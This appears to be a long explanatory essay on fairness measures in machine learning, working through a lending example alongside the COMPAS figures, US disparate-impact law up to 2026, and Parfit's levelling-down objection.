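Mathematicians have worked out when individual fairness is compatible with a group measure, but mainly for demographic parity, not equalised odds. The formal argument in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* also concerns demographic parity.

Dwork and colleagues show that if a lender obeys the similarity condition and no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest possible gap in approval rates between two groups equals the Earthmover distance between them. If each group is represented as a pile of earth spread along the range of credit scores, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. The work of moving part of a pile is that part's share of the total times the distance it travels. Individual fairness therefore guarantees approximate demographic parity only if the Earthmover distance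 is small.

In the lender's case, turning group A's score distribution into group B's means moving 35% of group A from 0.857 to 0.152 and another 44% from 0.273 to 0.152. Multiplying each share by the distance it moves and adding the results gives 0.30, so an individually fair lender's approval rate could be up to 30 percentage points higher for group A than for group B. The lender would reach this limit by approving each applicant with a probability equal to their score.

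The proof works for any two sets of people, so we can also apply it to the good borrowers in each group, and to the defaulters. Under the same metric, an individually fair lender's true positive rates could differ between the groups by up to 16.5 points, and its false positive rates by up to 20.7 points. Individual fairness therefore doesn't guarantee equalised odds here, but we can't tell from these limits when a useful predictor could satisfy both.

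Dwork and colleagues also consider what to do when the groups are far apart. Suppose nearly all members of a minority have low credit scores, and a company shows its better loan offers only to people with high scores. Requiring both demographic parity and individual fairness would force the company to treat almost everyone the same. Without demographic parity, however, a company that wanted to avoid the minority could show a deliberately hostile advertisement to everyone with a low score. The company would drive away most of the minority and keep most of its other customers without violating individual fairness.

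Their compromise keeps demographic parity and applies the similarity condition strictly only within each group. It matches members of the disadvantaged group with the most similar members of the other group it can, and treats them like their matches. In the running example, group B's strong applicants would match group A's strong applicants. Each refused applicant in group B would match a strong applicant in group A 44% of the time and a refused applicant in group A the rest of the time. If group A's strong applicants had a 58.4% chance of a loan and its refused applicants had none, group B's refused applicants would have a chance of about 26%. Both groups would have an approval rate of 32.7%, but group B's refused applicants would have a better chance of a loan than some people in group A with higher scores.

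A different approach is to adjust the metric so that the strongest members of each group count as similar. Dwork and colleagues connect this with the view that scores may not reflect potential that people lacked the resources to develop.

*On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (Xu and Strohmer, 2024) studies corrections that achieve demographic parity, fully or partly, while changing the original scores as little as possible. Keeping changes small excludes trivial solutions such as giving everyone the same score. In the paper's example, a college predicts students' grades. If men and women are equally numerous, the best correction takes the man and the woman at each percentile of their own groups and gives both the average of their two predictions. A man and a woman who originally had the same predicted grade can therefore receive different corrected grades.

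Such people are at distance zero, so the similarity condition forbids any difference between them. Xu and Strohmer prove that, under mild assumptions, every correction of this kind violates the condition unless the original scores already satisfied demographic parity. Multiplying the permitted differences by any fixed number doesn't help, because the result is still zero, and adding random noise that averages to zero doesn't help either.

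These corrections can be compatible with a looser version of individual fairness, which requires that people who start within a distance ε of each other end up less than δ apart. A correction that achieves full demographic parity meets this requirement if it changes nobody's score by more than (δ − ε)/2. Suppose two equally large groups have the same spread of scores but averages of 0.6 and 0.3. The best correction lowers every score in the first group by 0.15 and raises every score in the second by 0.15. If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.2, changes of up to 0.075 are guaranteed to meet the requirement. The decision-maker could therefore make half the correction, leaving a gap of 0.15 between the averages.

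Xu and Strohmer describe the conflict as one between two ideas of similarity. People may be alike because they have the same rank within their own groups or the same position in the whole population. Those who favour comparing ranks within groups need a reason to think that the same rank means the same merit.

### Is there a conflict of principle?

Binns argues that group and individual measures don't reflect conflicting principles. Researchers tend to associate individual fairness with consistency, Aristotle's idea that we should treat like cases alike, and group fairness with egalitarianism. One common form of egalitarianism holds that people shouldn't be worse off because of bad luck rather than their own choices. But we need more than consistency to decide which cases are alike, and egalitarian beliefs can help. Egalitarians also have reason to want consistency, because it removes luck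 from decisions.

In Binns's main example, a college accepts a smaller share of applicants from one group than from another, and the admissions panel must decide why. Suppose it concludes that adversity lowers the disadvantaged group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. The panel could then use an individual measure that treats an applicant from that group with a score of 1500 as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600. It could also use a group measure, such as demographic parity or equal error rates. If it instead concludes that the gap results from free choices, it could compare unadjusted scores or require equal calibration.

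On this view, the measures conflict when they reflect different beliefs about what caused the gap. Someone who compares unadjusted scores assumes that the gap did not arise from injustice, while someone who uses demographic parity assumes that it did. Binns points out that two group measures can conflict for the same reason, as calibration and equal false positive rates did in the COMPAS dispute.

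Binns is right that individual fairness doesn't require unadjusted scores. A panel that accepts the 100 points can admit a disadvantaged applicant with 1550 ahead of a more advantaged one with 1600 and still treat like cases alike. But the rejected applicant may dispute the 100 points. Binns acknowledges a similar complaint in an example about a bank whose clerks have been more lenient with men who repay late. Whether the bank adjusts its similarity metric or its group measure, a man could object that he lost a loan to a "less qualified" woman. Binns replies that such complaints fail unless the person making them rejects the assumption of injustice.

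The argument therefore turns much of the disagreement into one about which metric to use. This is still progress, because evidence about how clerks treated late payments can help settle whether an adjustment is justified. Evidence is less likely to show exactly how large the adjustment should be. An average adjustment of 100 points will also be too large for some members of the disadvantaged group and too small for others.

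*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) takes up Binns's point from a causal perspective and argues that the conflict disappears if analysts model a fairer world, in which several group measures hold automatically. But people would first have to agree on what that world looks like, which raises much the same disagreement.

Agreeing on the cause doesn't ensure that the measures are compatible. Suppose the lender believes that injustice has lowered every score in group B by the same amount, and adds a bonus to those scores before comparing applicants. Strong applicants in the two groups have the same score, but their chances under the equalised-odds lottery differ by 0.1875, so individual fairness requires a bonus of at least that size. The bonus also brings group B's refused applicants closer to group A's strong ones. Their chances differ by 0.6875, which limits the bonus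 to about 0.018. No sensible bonus meets both requirements. Binns could answer that the lender has chosen the wrong group measure for its beliefs. That may be right, but a lender that must satisfy equalised odds still faces a practical conflict.

### Different thresholds for different groups

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, apply this idea to fairness measures and examine the moral objections to Hardt and colleagues' method.

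One objection is that separate thresholds hold each group to a different standard. If a lender required a 75% chance of repayment in group A and 50% in group B, an applicant with a 60% chance would be rejected in group A but approved in group B. This seems to violate formal equality of opportunity, which requires decision-makers to judge applicants only on relevant attributes.

There are two main replies. The first applies when the scores themselves are biased. Suppose managers' prejudice takes 5 points off every woman's appraisal score. A single threshold of 70 then requires a true performance of 75 from women and 70 from men. Lowering the women's threshold to 65 would restore a common standard. The second reply applies when scores are accurate but reflect unjust circumstances, such as unequal access to good schools. People who believe everyone should have a real chance to become qualified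 may accept different thresholds as partial compensation.

Both replies support a threshold that matches the size of the bias or disadvantage. Hardt and colleagues' method instead chooses thresholds that minimise the loss from errors while equalising the error rates. Weerts and colleagues point out that the method can't incorporate any further beliefs about who should benefit, so its thresholds might match the size of the bias or disadvantage only by chance.

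A lower threshold may also fail to help the right people. Weerts and colleagues imagine a disease that is harder to detect in one group because more of its members have no symptoms. Treatment can prevent the disease but has severe side effects. Lowering the threshold would treat more people in that group without identifying which of them need it.

### Leaving decisions to chance

Lotteries raise further objections. Many people believe that a good decision needs explicit reasons, and a refused applicant deserves a better explanation than that they lost a draw. Weerts and colleagues add that lotteries can treat identical people differently and make it harder to hold decision-makers to account. Lotteries also seem less acceptable as decisions become more serious.

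One could reply that some outcomes are so uncertain that nobody can give a good reason for choosing one borderline applicant over another. Hardt and colleagues' method seems to fit this reasoning, because it draws lots only for people with scores between the two thresholds. But Weerts and colleagues note that a badly calibrated score may not identify the real borderline cases, and that nothing limits how far apart the thresholds can be. The lender's correction, for example, draws lots for all 2,240 approved applicants in group A and all 3,160 refused applicants in group B, which is 67.5% of everyone who applied.

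*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) offers a more positive defence, based on the philosopher John Broome's theory of claims. People can have a claim to a good because they need, deserve or merit it. When there isn't enough for everyone, a lottery gives each claimant a "surrogate satisfaction", the next best thing to the good itself. People with stronger claims should have better chances, but their claims shouldn't completely override weaker ones.

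This defence supports some lotteries but not the lender's. If a better chance of repaying gives someone a stronger claim, refused applicants in group A have stronger claims than those in group B, because 27.3% of them would repay, compared with 15.2% in group B. Yet the lottery gives refused applicants in group A no chance of a loan and those in group B a 12.5% chance. A defender would have to show that applicants in group B have stronger claims for some other reason, such as past injustice. Loans also may not be scarce in the sense the defence requires, since the lender refuses people because it expects to lose money on them.

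Lotteries in which the chance rises gradually with the score fit Broome's theory better. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) uses randomised predictors to pursue individual fairness and considers whether they can also satisfy group measures. Xu and Strohmer warn against relying too heavily on randomness. With enough noise, a predictor can satisfy both individual fairness and demographic parity, but only because people's qualifications no longer affect its decisions.

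Chance can affect decisions even without a lottery. Equally accurate predictors can disagree about particular people, and *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) shows that corrections aimed only at group fairness and accuracy can make such disagreements worse. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) finds that running the same correction again can change which people it affects, whether the target is demographic parity or equalised odds. An applicant may therefore be refused a loan because of a random choice made during training, without anyone knowing that chance played a part, whereas a lender that draws lots can publish the odds. Long and colleagues recommend combining several corrected predictors, which makes individual results more consistent.

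## Which people an intervention is meant to benefit

The equalised-odds lottery described earlier gives group B 395 more loans, but it also reduces the number of good borrowers with a loan, across both groups, from 2,640 to 2,340. Whether this counts as success depends on whom the lender wanted to help. Choosing a rate settles part of that question, because a rate counts results only for the people in its denominator. The true positive rate, for example, covers only people who would repay.

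### Recounting the lottery

| People counted | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B applicants with a loan | 840 | 1,235 | +395 |
| Group B repayers with a loan | 720 | 780 | +60 |
| Group B defaulters with a loan | 120 | 455 | +335 |
| Group A repayers with a loan | 1,920 | 1,560 | −360 |
| Group A defaulters with a loan | 320 | 260 | −60 |
| Correct decisions, of 8,000 | 6,600 | 6,025 | −575 |

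The lottery clearly succeeds if the lender wanted to lend more to group B, since loans to that group rise by 47%. It also fully achieves the aim of giving good borrowers the same chance of a loan in both groups, which is now 65%. Most of the gap closes because good borrowers' chance falls by 15 points in group A, while it rises by only 5 in group B.

The lottery does much less to help good borrowers in group B. Another 60 of them get a loan, but the lender still refuses 420, and 335 of the 395 new loans go to people who will default. A lender that says it is "helping group B" could mean all 395 new borrowers or only the 60 who will repay, so it should say in advance which it means.

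The lottery fails if the aim is to judge as many applicants correctly as possible. It also fails to keep people out of debts they can't repay, because it raises the number of defaulters with a loan from 440 to 715.

### Membership, merit and need

Counting every member of group B makes sense if the group's low repayment rate is a result of injustice. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* describes the view that a decision can compound an earlier injustice, and that decision-makers may sometimes have to discount the effects of that injustice even if their predictions become less accurate. On this view, people in group B who would default may also have a claim to help. But a loan that ends in default is a poor way to help them, and a grant or easier terms might do more good.

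*Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) offers a general way to choose the population. We first decide what would justify one person doing better than another, such as need, desert or contribution. We then compare groups only among people who are equal in that respect. The procedure is unfair if their prospects still differ by group.

In an example adapted from Long, a teacher grades papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. The Buddhists get 3 As and 300 Bs, and the Muslims get 300 As and 3 Bs. Two-thirds of the As and two-thirds of the Bs are correct in each group, so the grades are equally reliable. But among students who wrote an A paper, 200 of the 201 Muslims get an A and only 2 of the 102 Buddhists do. If the quality of a paper is what justifies its grade, the students who wrote A papers are the right people to compare, and their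 chances of getting an A were very unequal.

The same principle can give us reason not to use error rates at all. If need justifies the help, as with a hardship grant, we should compare equally needy people, and loan repayment records don't identify them. Loi and colleagues accept that, in most cases, fairness may not depend on either equal error rates or equal reliability.

Who counts as qualified also depends on the programme. Suppose 400 of group B's 2,800 defaulters would repay at a lower interest rate. These 400 people are not in the denominator of the true positive rate, so a lender that judged itself by that measure alone would have no reason to consider them.

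Matching is another way to find the right people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beigang proposes pairing members of two groups who are alike in every respect except group membership, then checking predictive parity and equalised odds among the matched people. This should remove the differences in base rates that make the two conditions conflict.

Matching can also remove the people who have a complaint. If the lender matched its applicants on credit score, only the 840 strong applicants in group B would have matches, because no refused applicant in group B has the same score as anyone in group A. The lender approves everyone in the matched sample, so no gap remains, but the comparison leaves out the 480 good borrowers in group B whom the lender refused.

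Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise the deeper objection that we can't neatly separate race or sex from everything that goes with it. If society steers men towards mathematics, having a mathematics degree is part of what being male involves, so matching men and women on their degrees removes part of the difference the matching was meant to isolate. Weinberger replies that causal comparisons still make sense if they concern the signals of race or sex that a decision-maker receives. An analyst who matches people has to take a side in this dispute, if only by choosing which features to match.

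### Subgroups that averages hide

Equal rates between two groups can hide large differences within them. In 2018 Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu called this problem fairness gerrymandering. Suppose half of the good borrowers in each of the lender's groups are women, and the results after the lottery are as follows.

| Good borrowers approved | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
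| Group A | 930 of 1,200 (77.5%) | 630 of 1,200 (52.5%) | 65% |
| Group B | 240 of 600 (40%) | 540 of 600 (90%) | 65% |
| Both groups | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The lender satisfies equal opportunity between groups A and B and between women and men, so an auditor who checked each attribute separately would find nothing wrong. But among good borrowers in group B, men have a 90% chance of getting a loan and women have a 40% chance.

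Kearns and colleagues propose checking a very large family of subgroups at once. One algorithm searches for the subgroup with the worst violation, another adjusts the predictor to reduce it, and the two alternate until no serious violation remains. The method weights each gap by the subgroup's share of the population. The women who would repay in group B make up 7.5% of the lender's applicants and their rate is 25 points below average, so their weighted gap is only about 1.9 points. The weighting prevents chance results in tiny subgroups from dominating the audit, but it also gives small minorities less protection.

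Ten yes-or-no attributes divide a population into 1,024 combinations. That would leave the lender with fewer than eight applicants in each, too few for a meaningful true positive rate, so somebody must decide which subgroups matter. Loi and colleagues include an intersection such as white men only if it is socially salient, meaning that being seen as a member affects how others treat a person in many areas of life. According to *Relative notions of fairness*, an employer who rejects left-handed applicants is being arbitrary, but handedness would become a special concern only if people lost opportunities across society because of it.

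Looking first at groups whose disadvantage has a familiar name is sensible, but it does less for people whose disadvantage has none, such as applicants from a single badly served district. A search over many subgroups may be the only way to find them.

### People who never apply

The lender's 8,000 applicants don't include everyone who could use a loan. Suppose another 1,000 people in group B would repay a loan but don't apply because they expect a refusal. The lender approves 60% of the good borrowers in group B who apply, but only 33% of all the good borrowers in group B who would like a loan (720 of 2,200). The equalised-odds lottery would raise that 33% to 35%.

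A lender could even raise its true positive rate by discouraging people from applying. If 300 of the 480 good borrowers it refuses in group B stopped applying, its rate for that group would rise from 60% to 80%, the same as in group A, without the lender making any more loans.

People can also be excluded before they know there is anything to apply for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Lambrecht and Tucker of an advertisement for careers in science and technology. The advertiser wanted it to reach men and women equally, but it reached more men. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute this to other advertisers outbidding this one for women's attention, which is more valuable commercially. An employer that later compared its male and female applicants fairly would have no record of the women who never saw the advertisement.

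Figures from a single lender also don't show what happens to applicants at other lenders. Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary refusal isn't a moral concern in itself but may become one if every other lender makes the same mistake, because the applicant then can't borrow at all. Suppose a second lender has the same error rates as the first. Of group B's good borrowers, 16% (192 people) will be refused by both lenders if the two make their mistakes independently, and 40% (480 people) if they use the same predictor. Each lender's true positive rate is 60% in either case. An evaluator would have to follow applicants from lender to lender to find the people whom everyone refuses.

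### People at risk and people who would benefit

An intervention could instead aim to benefit the worst-off individuals, whichever group they belong to. Group membership is at best a rough guide to who they are. The lender originally refused 480 good borrowers in each group. The lottery gives loans to 60 of those in group B and none of those in group A, although some of those in group A may be just as short of money.

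Programmes often rank people by their risk of a bad outcome. But the people at greatest risk may not be those the programme would help. Suppose a training course cuts the risk of long-term unemployment from 80% to 75% for 100 people, and from 50% to 25% for another 100. The course has 100 places. Without it, 130 of the 200 would become long-term unemployed.

| | Places go to the 80% group | Places go to the 50% group |
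|---|---|---|
| Cases prevented | 5 | 25 |
| People still long-term unemployed | 125 | 105 |
| Precision | 80% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 62% | 38% |
| False positive rate | 29% | 71% |

The last three rows treat a place on the course as a prediction that the person would become unemployed without it. Ranking by risk scores better on all three, yet it prevents only a fifth as many cases of unemployment. Improving the risk predictor, or equalising its errors between groups, wouldn't fix this, because it estimates who would become unemployed without the course rather than who would benefit from it.

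*Relative notions of fairness* notes that people may count as alike because they have equal need or would benefit equally, not only because they have equal merit. Need and benefit conflict in this example. If the places go to the people who would benefit most, the others still have an 80% risk, and the difference in risk between the two groups of 100 grows from 30 points to 55. Someone who gives strong priority to the worst-off could accept preventing fewer cases to avoid that. But giving the places to the high-risk group would leave 20 more people out of work, and the course would change the result for only 5 of the 100 people who took it. A course that worked for people at high risk would be better than ranking people by either need or benefit for this one.

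### Counterfactual equalised odds and principal fairness

Ordinary records make it hard to compare the right people because a programme changes the recorded outcomes, as with the tutored pupil described earlier. These changes can create a gap between groups even when the predictions were perfect.

Suppose a jobcentre has 200 clients in each of two groups. In each group, its predictor correctly identifies the 100 people who would become long-term unemployed without help, and the jobcentre sends them on a course. The other 100 would find work anyway. Because of the course, 40 people in the first group and 10 in the second find work. Of the 140 people in the first group who find work, 40 now look like false positives in the records, a rate of 29%. In the second group, the rate is 10 out of 110, or 9%. An auditor would report unequal errors, but the predictor made none, and the rates differ only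 because the course worked better for the first group.

Counterfactual equalised odds avoids this by sorting people according to what would have happened without the programme. Write Y(0) for that outcome, with 1 meaning unemployment. The condition is:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = 1, G = B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = 0, G = B)

The jobcentre satisfies both equations, with rates of 100% and 0% in each group. But nobody observes Y(0) for people who took the course. Alan Mishler, Edward Kennedy and Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2021 how to estimate the necessary rates and then correct a predictor after training, much as Hardt and colleagues do. Their estimates assume that the recorded features capture everything that affected both who received the programme and how they fared, and that some people with similar features went without it.

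The lender needs to know what would happen if it approved each loan, and the example specifies this for every applicant. The error rates in the example are therefore already based on counterfactual outcomes.

Counterfactual equalised odds identifies the people at risk but not the people who would benefit. Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang's principal fairness uses each person's outcome both with and without the programme. If the training course never makes anyone unemployed, the two groups of a hundred divide as follows.

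| Outcome | 80% group | 50% group |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed only without the course | 5 | 25 |
| Unemployed either way | 75 | 25 |
| In work either way | 20 | 50 |

Principal fairness requires people in the same row to have the same chance of a place, whichever group they belong to. Suppose the two groups of 100 are older and younger workers, and the jobcentre gives places to 40 of the 80 older people who would otherwise be unemployed and 25 of the 50 younger ones. The rate is 50% for both, so counterfactual equalised odds holds if nobody else gets a place. But the 40 older people could all come from the 75 whom the course can't help, while the 25 younger people could be the ones it can help. Then all the younger people who would benefit would get a place, but none of the older ones would.

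Principal fairness is much closer to what we want to know about a programme, but it is also much harder to check. Each person either takes the course or doesn't, so nobody can see which row they belong to. A randomised trial shows only the average effect in each group, unless we assume, as here, that the course harms nobody. The trial can then show how many people are in each row, but estimating how a jobcentre treats each row requires further assumptions about how it chooses people. Principal fairness also doesn't guarantee that a policy is effective. A jobcentre that allocated its 100 places by lottery would satisfy it, but would prevent 15 cases on average, 10 fewer than if it ranked people by benefit.

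### When an error is a benefit

Changing a programme from jail to helpful services can reverse who has a complaint, even if every prediction stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2019 article by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson for this point. ProPublica's figures for COMPAS illustrate this reversal.

| Share of defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
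| Low-risk label, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |

If a high-risk label leads to detention, the people in the top row lose their freedom needlessly, and Black defendants fare worse. If the label instead leads to housing or drug treatment that people are free to refuse, the people in the top row gain something they didn't strictly need. The people in the bottom row, who went on to reoffend, lose out because they had no help, and white defendants are more likely to be among them.

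An evaluator who reported only false positive rates would miss this reversal. For detention, the people to compare are those who would be safe to release; for support, they are those who need it or, preferably, those it would help.

The reversal is sometimes only partial. When places are limited, a false positive may take a place from someone who would have benefited. Some support also comes with supervision or stigma, so a person who didn't need it may be worse off. Mayson nevertheless thinks courts should respond to high risk with support instead of restraint where they can, which would reduce the harm of a mistaken label for everyone.

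### The testing debate of the 1970s

Researchers in educational testing had already argued about which applicants a fair selection rule should protect. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that applicants who would succeed if selected should have the same chance of selection in every group. This criterion, now called equal opportunity, is meant to benefit those applicants.

Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick replied in 1976 that conditions like this have equally plausible counterparts for rejection. If applicants who would succeed deserve an equal chance of selection, then applicants who would fail seem to deserve an equal chance of rejection. Setting each group's cut-off to satisfy one condition will usually violate the other. The lender had this problem when it reversed half of its refusals in group B, which closed the gap in true positive rates but widened the gap in false positive rates.

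Predictive parity also has a counterpart for refusals. The lender's approvals are equally reliable in both groups, but its refusals are less reliable in group A, where 27.3% of the people it refuses would have repaid, compared with 15.2% in group B.

Petersen and Novick concluded that these conditions were unsatisfactory as definitions of fairness. They recommended stating openly how much each result is worth and then choosing the rule with the highest expected value. Equalised odds avoids their first contradiction by imposing Cole's condition and its mirror image together, using a lottery if necessary, but it doesn't show whether the result is worth having.

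Their approach makes the choice of population explicit. Suppose the lender values a loan to someone in group B more than a loan to someone in group A. If every loan counts, the lottery adds 395 loans in group B and removes 420 in group A, so it is worthwhile if a loan in group B is worth at least 1.06 times as much as one in group A. If only loans to good borrowers count, the lottery adds 60 and removes 360, so a loan in group B must be worth at least six times as much. People who agree on how much extra weight group B deserves could therefore still disagree about the lottery if they count different borrowers.

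### Do claims belong to groups or individuals?

American employment law has had to answer this question in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional harm based on a characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately and unjustifiably harms a group, whatever the intention.

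The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978) concerned disparate treatment. The city's water and power department had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees, and it required the women to pay more into the pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was accurate, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination against "any individual", and many women die younger than the average man. LSD.law's *City of Los Angeles Department of Water v. Manhart*, a guide for law students, summarises the ruling as protecting "individuals, not statistical classes".

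The department's predictions were accurate for women as a group and for men as a group, so the case is a counterexample to the idea that accuracy within groups is enough for fairness. The case would also create difficulties for an employer that used the equalised-odds lottery to hire people, because the employer would withdraw 18.75% of its offers to group A, and none to group B, solely because of group membership.

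The ruling stops an employer from using one particular generalisation, even a true one. It didn't require employers to judge each person separately, which no pension fund could do, and equal contributions still make people who die early pay for those who live long. Ignoring a real difference between people can be the fair thing to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from Schauer, in which airports screen everyone's bags although some passengers pose less risk than others.

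*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) was a disparate impact case that depended on which denominator to use. Winnie Teal and three other Black state employees had been provisional supervisors for nearly two years, according to Quimbee's *Connecticut v. Teal*, but failed the written test required to keep the post. Quimbee counts 48 Black and 259 white candidates. The middle row below is derived from the results given in a Cato Institute article.

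| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test, of all candidates | 54% | 80% |
| Promoted, of those who passed | 42% | 17% |
| Promoted, of all candidates | 22.9% | 13.5% |

Connecticut argued that the overall result mattered, and Black candidates had done better overall. Lasker (1990) notes in *Appearance of Justice and the Bottom Line Defense* that most federal courts that had considered this defence had accepted it. But the promotion of 11 other Black candidates had not helped Teal, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the defence by five votes to four, holding that this part of Title VII mainly protects the individual employee, not the minority group as a whole.

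Justice Powell objected in dissent, with some justification, that the plaintiffs had used group figures to prove discrimination and then refused to let the state use them in its defence. About 52 white candidates failed the same test. If the test didn't measure ability to do the job, they were excluded for an equally bad reason, but they had no disparate-impact claim because it didn't disadvantage their group. Teal's right was an individual one, but she had it only because of how other Black candidates had performed.

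The majority still seems right that one person's gain can't settle another's complaint. By the same reasoning, giving loans to 60 more good borrowers in group B does not settle the complaints of the 420 whom the lender still refuses. But some harms are more than the sum of individual complaints. *Relative notions of fairness* describes the view that demeaning treatment harms the standing of a whole group, including members who never applied for anything. Group rates can therefore provide evidence that a practice wrongs individuals, and they can also measure a group's position in society. A correction that improves the group's position may leave most of the individual wrongs in place.

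### Disparate impact since 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability and to remove it from their regulations. The order left in place the disparate-impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991, because an executive order can't repeal a statute. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules on federally funded programmes in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

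The fullest legal argument for the change is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June. It concludes that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone. It argues that such liability pressures employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was itself illegal discrimination.

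The opinion still allows group statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, subject to three limits. An employer need only show that its practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. The person suing must prove that this practice, and not an outside cause, produced the disparity. They must also identify an alternative that would work equally well for the employer and have less disparate impact.

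Title VII covers employment, not lending, but the lender's options illustrate the last of these limits. If the lender already held the rent records, using them would close the gap in true positive rates and raise its profit by 60, so refusing to use them would be suspicious. The lottery would not count as an alternative, because it costs the lender most of its profit. This resembles Fleisher's use of fairness measures as evidence, but under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, a gap matters only if it points to likely intent to discriminate, not if the lender merely neglected good borrowers in one group.

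Both sides now appeal to individual rights. In *Teal*, that appeal strengthened disparate-impact claims, because an employer couldn't use later promotions to offset a bad test. The 2026 opinion extends the reasoning of *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) to disparate impact. *Ames* was a disparate-treatment case in which the Supreme Court held that Title VII gives every individual the same protection, whether they belong to a minority or a majority. The two sides can therefore agree that claims belong to individuals and still disagree about what a gap between groups should prove.

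The opinion doesn't bind the courts. In August 2026 SHRM, a professional body for HR staff, reported that the law was unchanged and that employers should still expect private lawsuits. New York and New Jersey had recently expanded disparate-impact liability, and Illinois and Maryland had passed laws codifying it. The EEOC has also proposed withdrawing its 1978 guidelines on testing and selection, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Withdrawal would leave disparate-impact claims in place but remove the framework that employers have used for decades to check their selection procedures.

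## Closing a gap or making people better off

Two corrections described earlier would each close the gap between the lender's true positive rates, so they score the same on equal opportunity. Cancelling a random quarter of group A's approvals takes loans from 480 good borrowers and gives nobody in group B a loan. Approving a random half of the applicants refused in group B gives loans to 240 more good borrowers and to 1,340 people who will default.

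A lender that wants to keep its profit will close the gap by cancelling approvals in group A. Closing it by one percentage point costs the lender the earnings from 12 repaid loans if it lowers group A's rate, and from 189 if it raises group B's. The difference is large because most of the people it refuses in group B would default. Reducing a gap by making the better-off group worse off is called levelling down.

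### Parfit's objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection in a 1991 lecture, published as *Equality or Priority?* (1995). It is aimed at people who believe that inequality is bad in itself, and not only because of its effects. The argument runs as follows:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it is always in one way an improvement.
2. Suppose a disaster makes the better-off as badly off as everyone else. Inequality disappears, but some people are worse off and nobody is better off.
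3. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must therefore say that the disaster was in one way an improvement.
4. Many people find that impossible to believe.

Parfit's harshest example is blinding everyone who can see, without giving their eyes to the blind. Most egalitarians would answer that this is wrong because equality isn't the only thing that matters. Larry Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some people are, but he would not blind anybody. Parfit replies that he is objecting to the claim that it is better even in one respect, since levelling down seems to have nothing good about it. Parfit (2012) adds that a moral theory can lead to the right overall verdict and still be implausible about which facts make an outcome better.

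People who share Temkin's view can resist that argument, but they would still reject a parity measure as the only test of success, because an evaluator who looks only at the gap is judging the lender as if equality were the only value.

We can also care about the worse-off without facing the objection. On one view, people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. On another, which Parfit calls the Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

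A more equal outcome can still be better on the Priority View. Suppose half the population has a well-being level of 100 and the other half 200. Someone who gives priority to the worse-off might prefer everyone to be at 140 because the people at 100 would gain, even though the average would fall from 150 to 140. Lowering the better-off half to 100 would benefit nobody, so on the Priority View there would be nothing good about it.

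### Levelling down in machine learning

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell apply the objection to fairness corrections in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). Most corrections are designed to shrink a gap between groups while keeping as much accuracy as possible. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that these methods often make the better-off group, or even every group, worse off, and that a single figure for the gap doesn't show who was harmed.

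One of their examples is cancer screening. Suppose a system detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Lowering the first figure to 70% would satisfy equal opportunity, but the system would miss 20 more of every 100 cancers in the first group, and the second group would be no better off.

Mittelstadt and colleagues use Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, another widely used toolkit, to demonstrate the problem. In *Leveling down in computer vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that existing corrections for image classifiers narrowed gaps by worsening performance in every group, most of all in the groups where it had been best.

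*OxonFair* (2024), which describes another fairness toolkit, attributes the lower true positive rates to the attempt to maximise accuracy. In the Adult income dataset, for example, more than 75% of people have the negative label, so a predictor that gave everyone that label would be more than 75% accurate. A method that protects accuracy can therefore close a gap, while losing little of it, by assigning the negative label more often.

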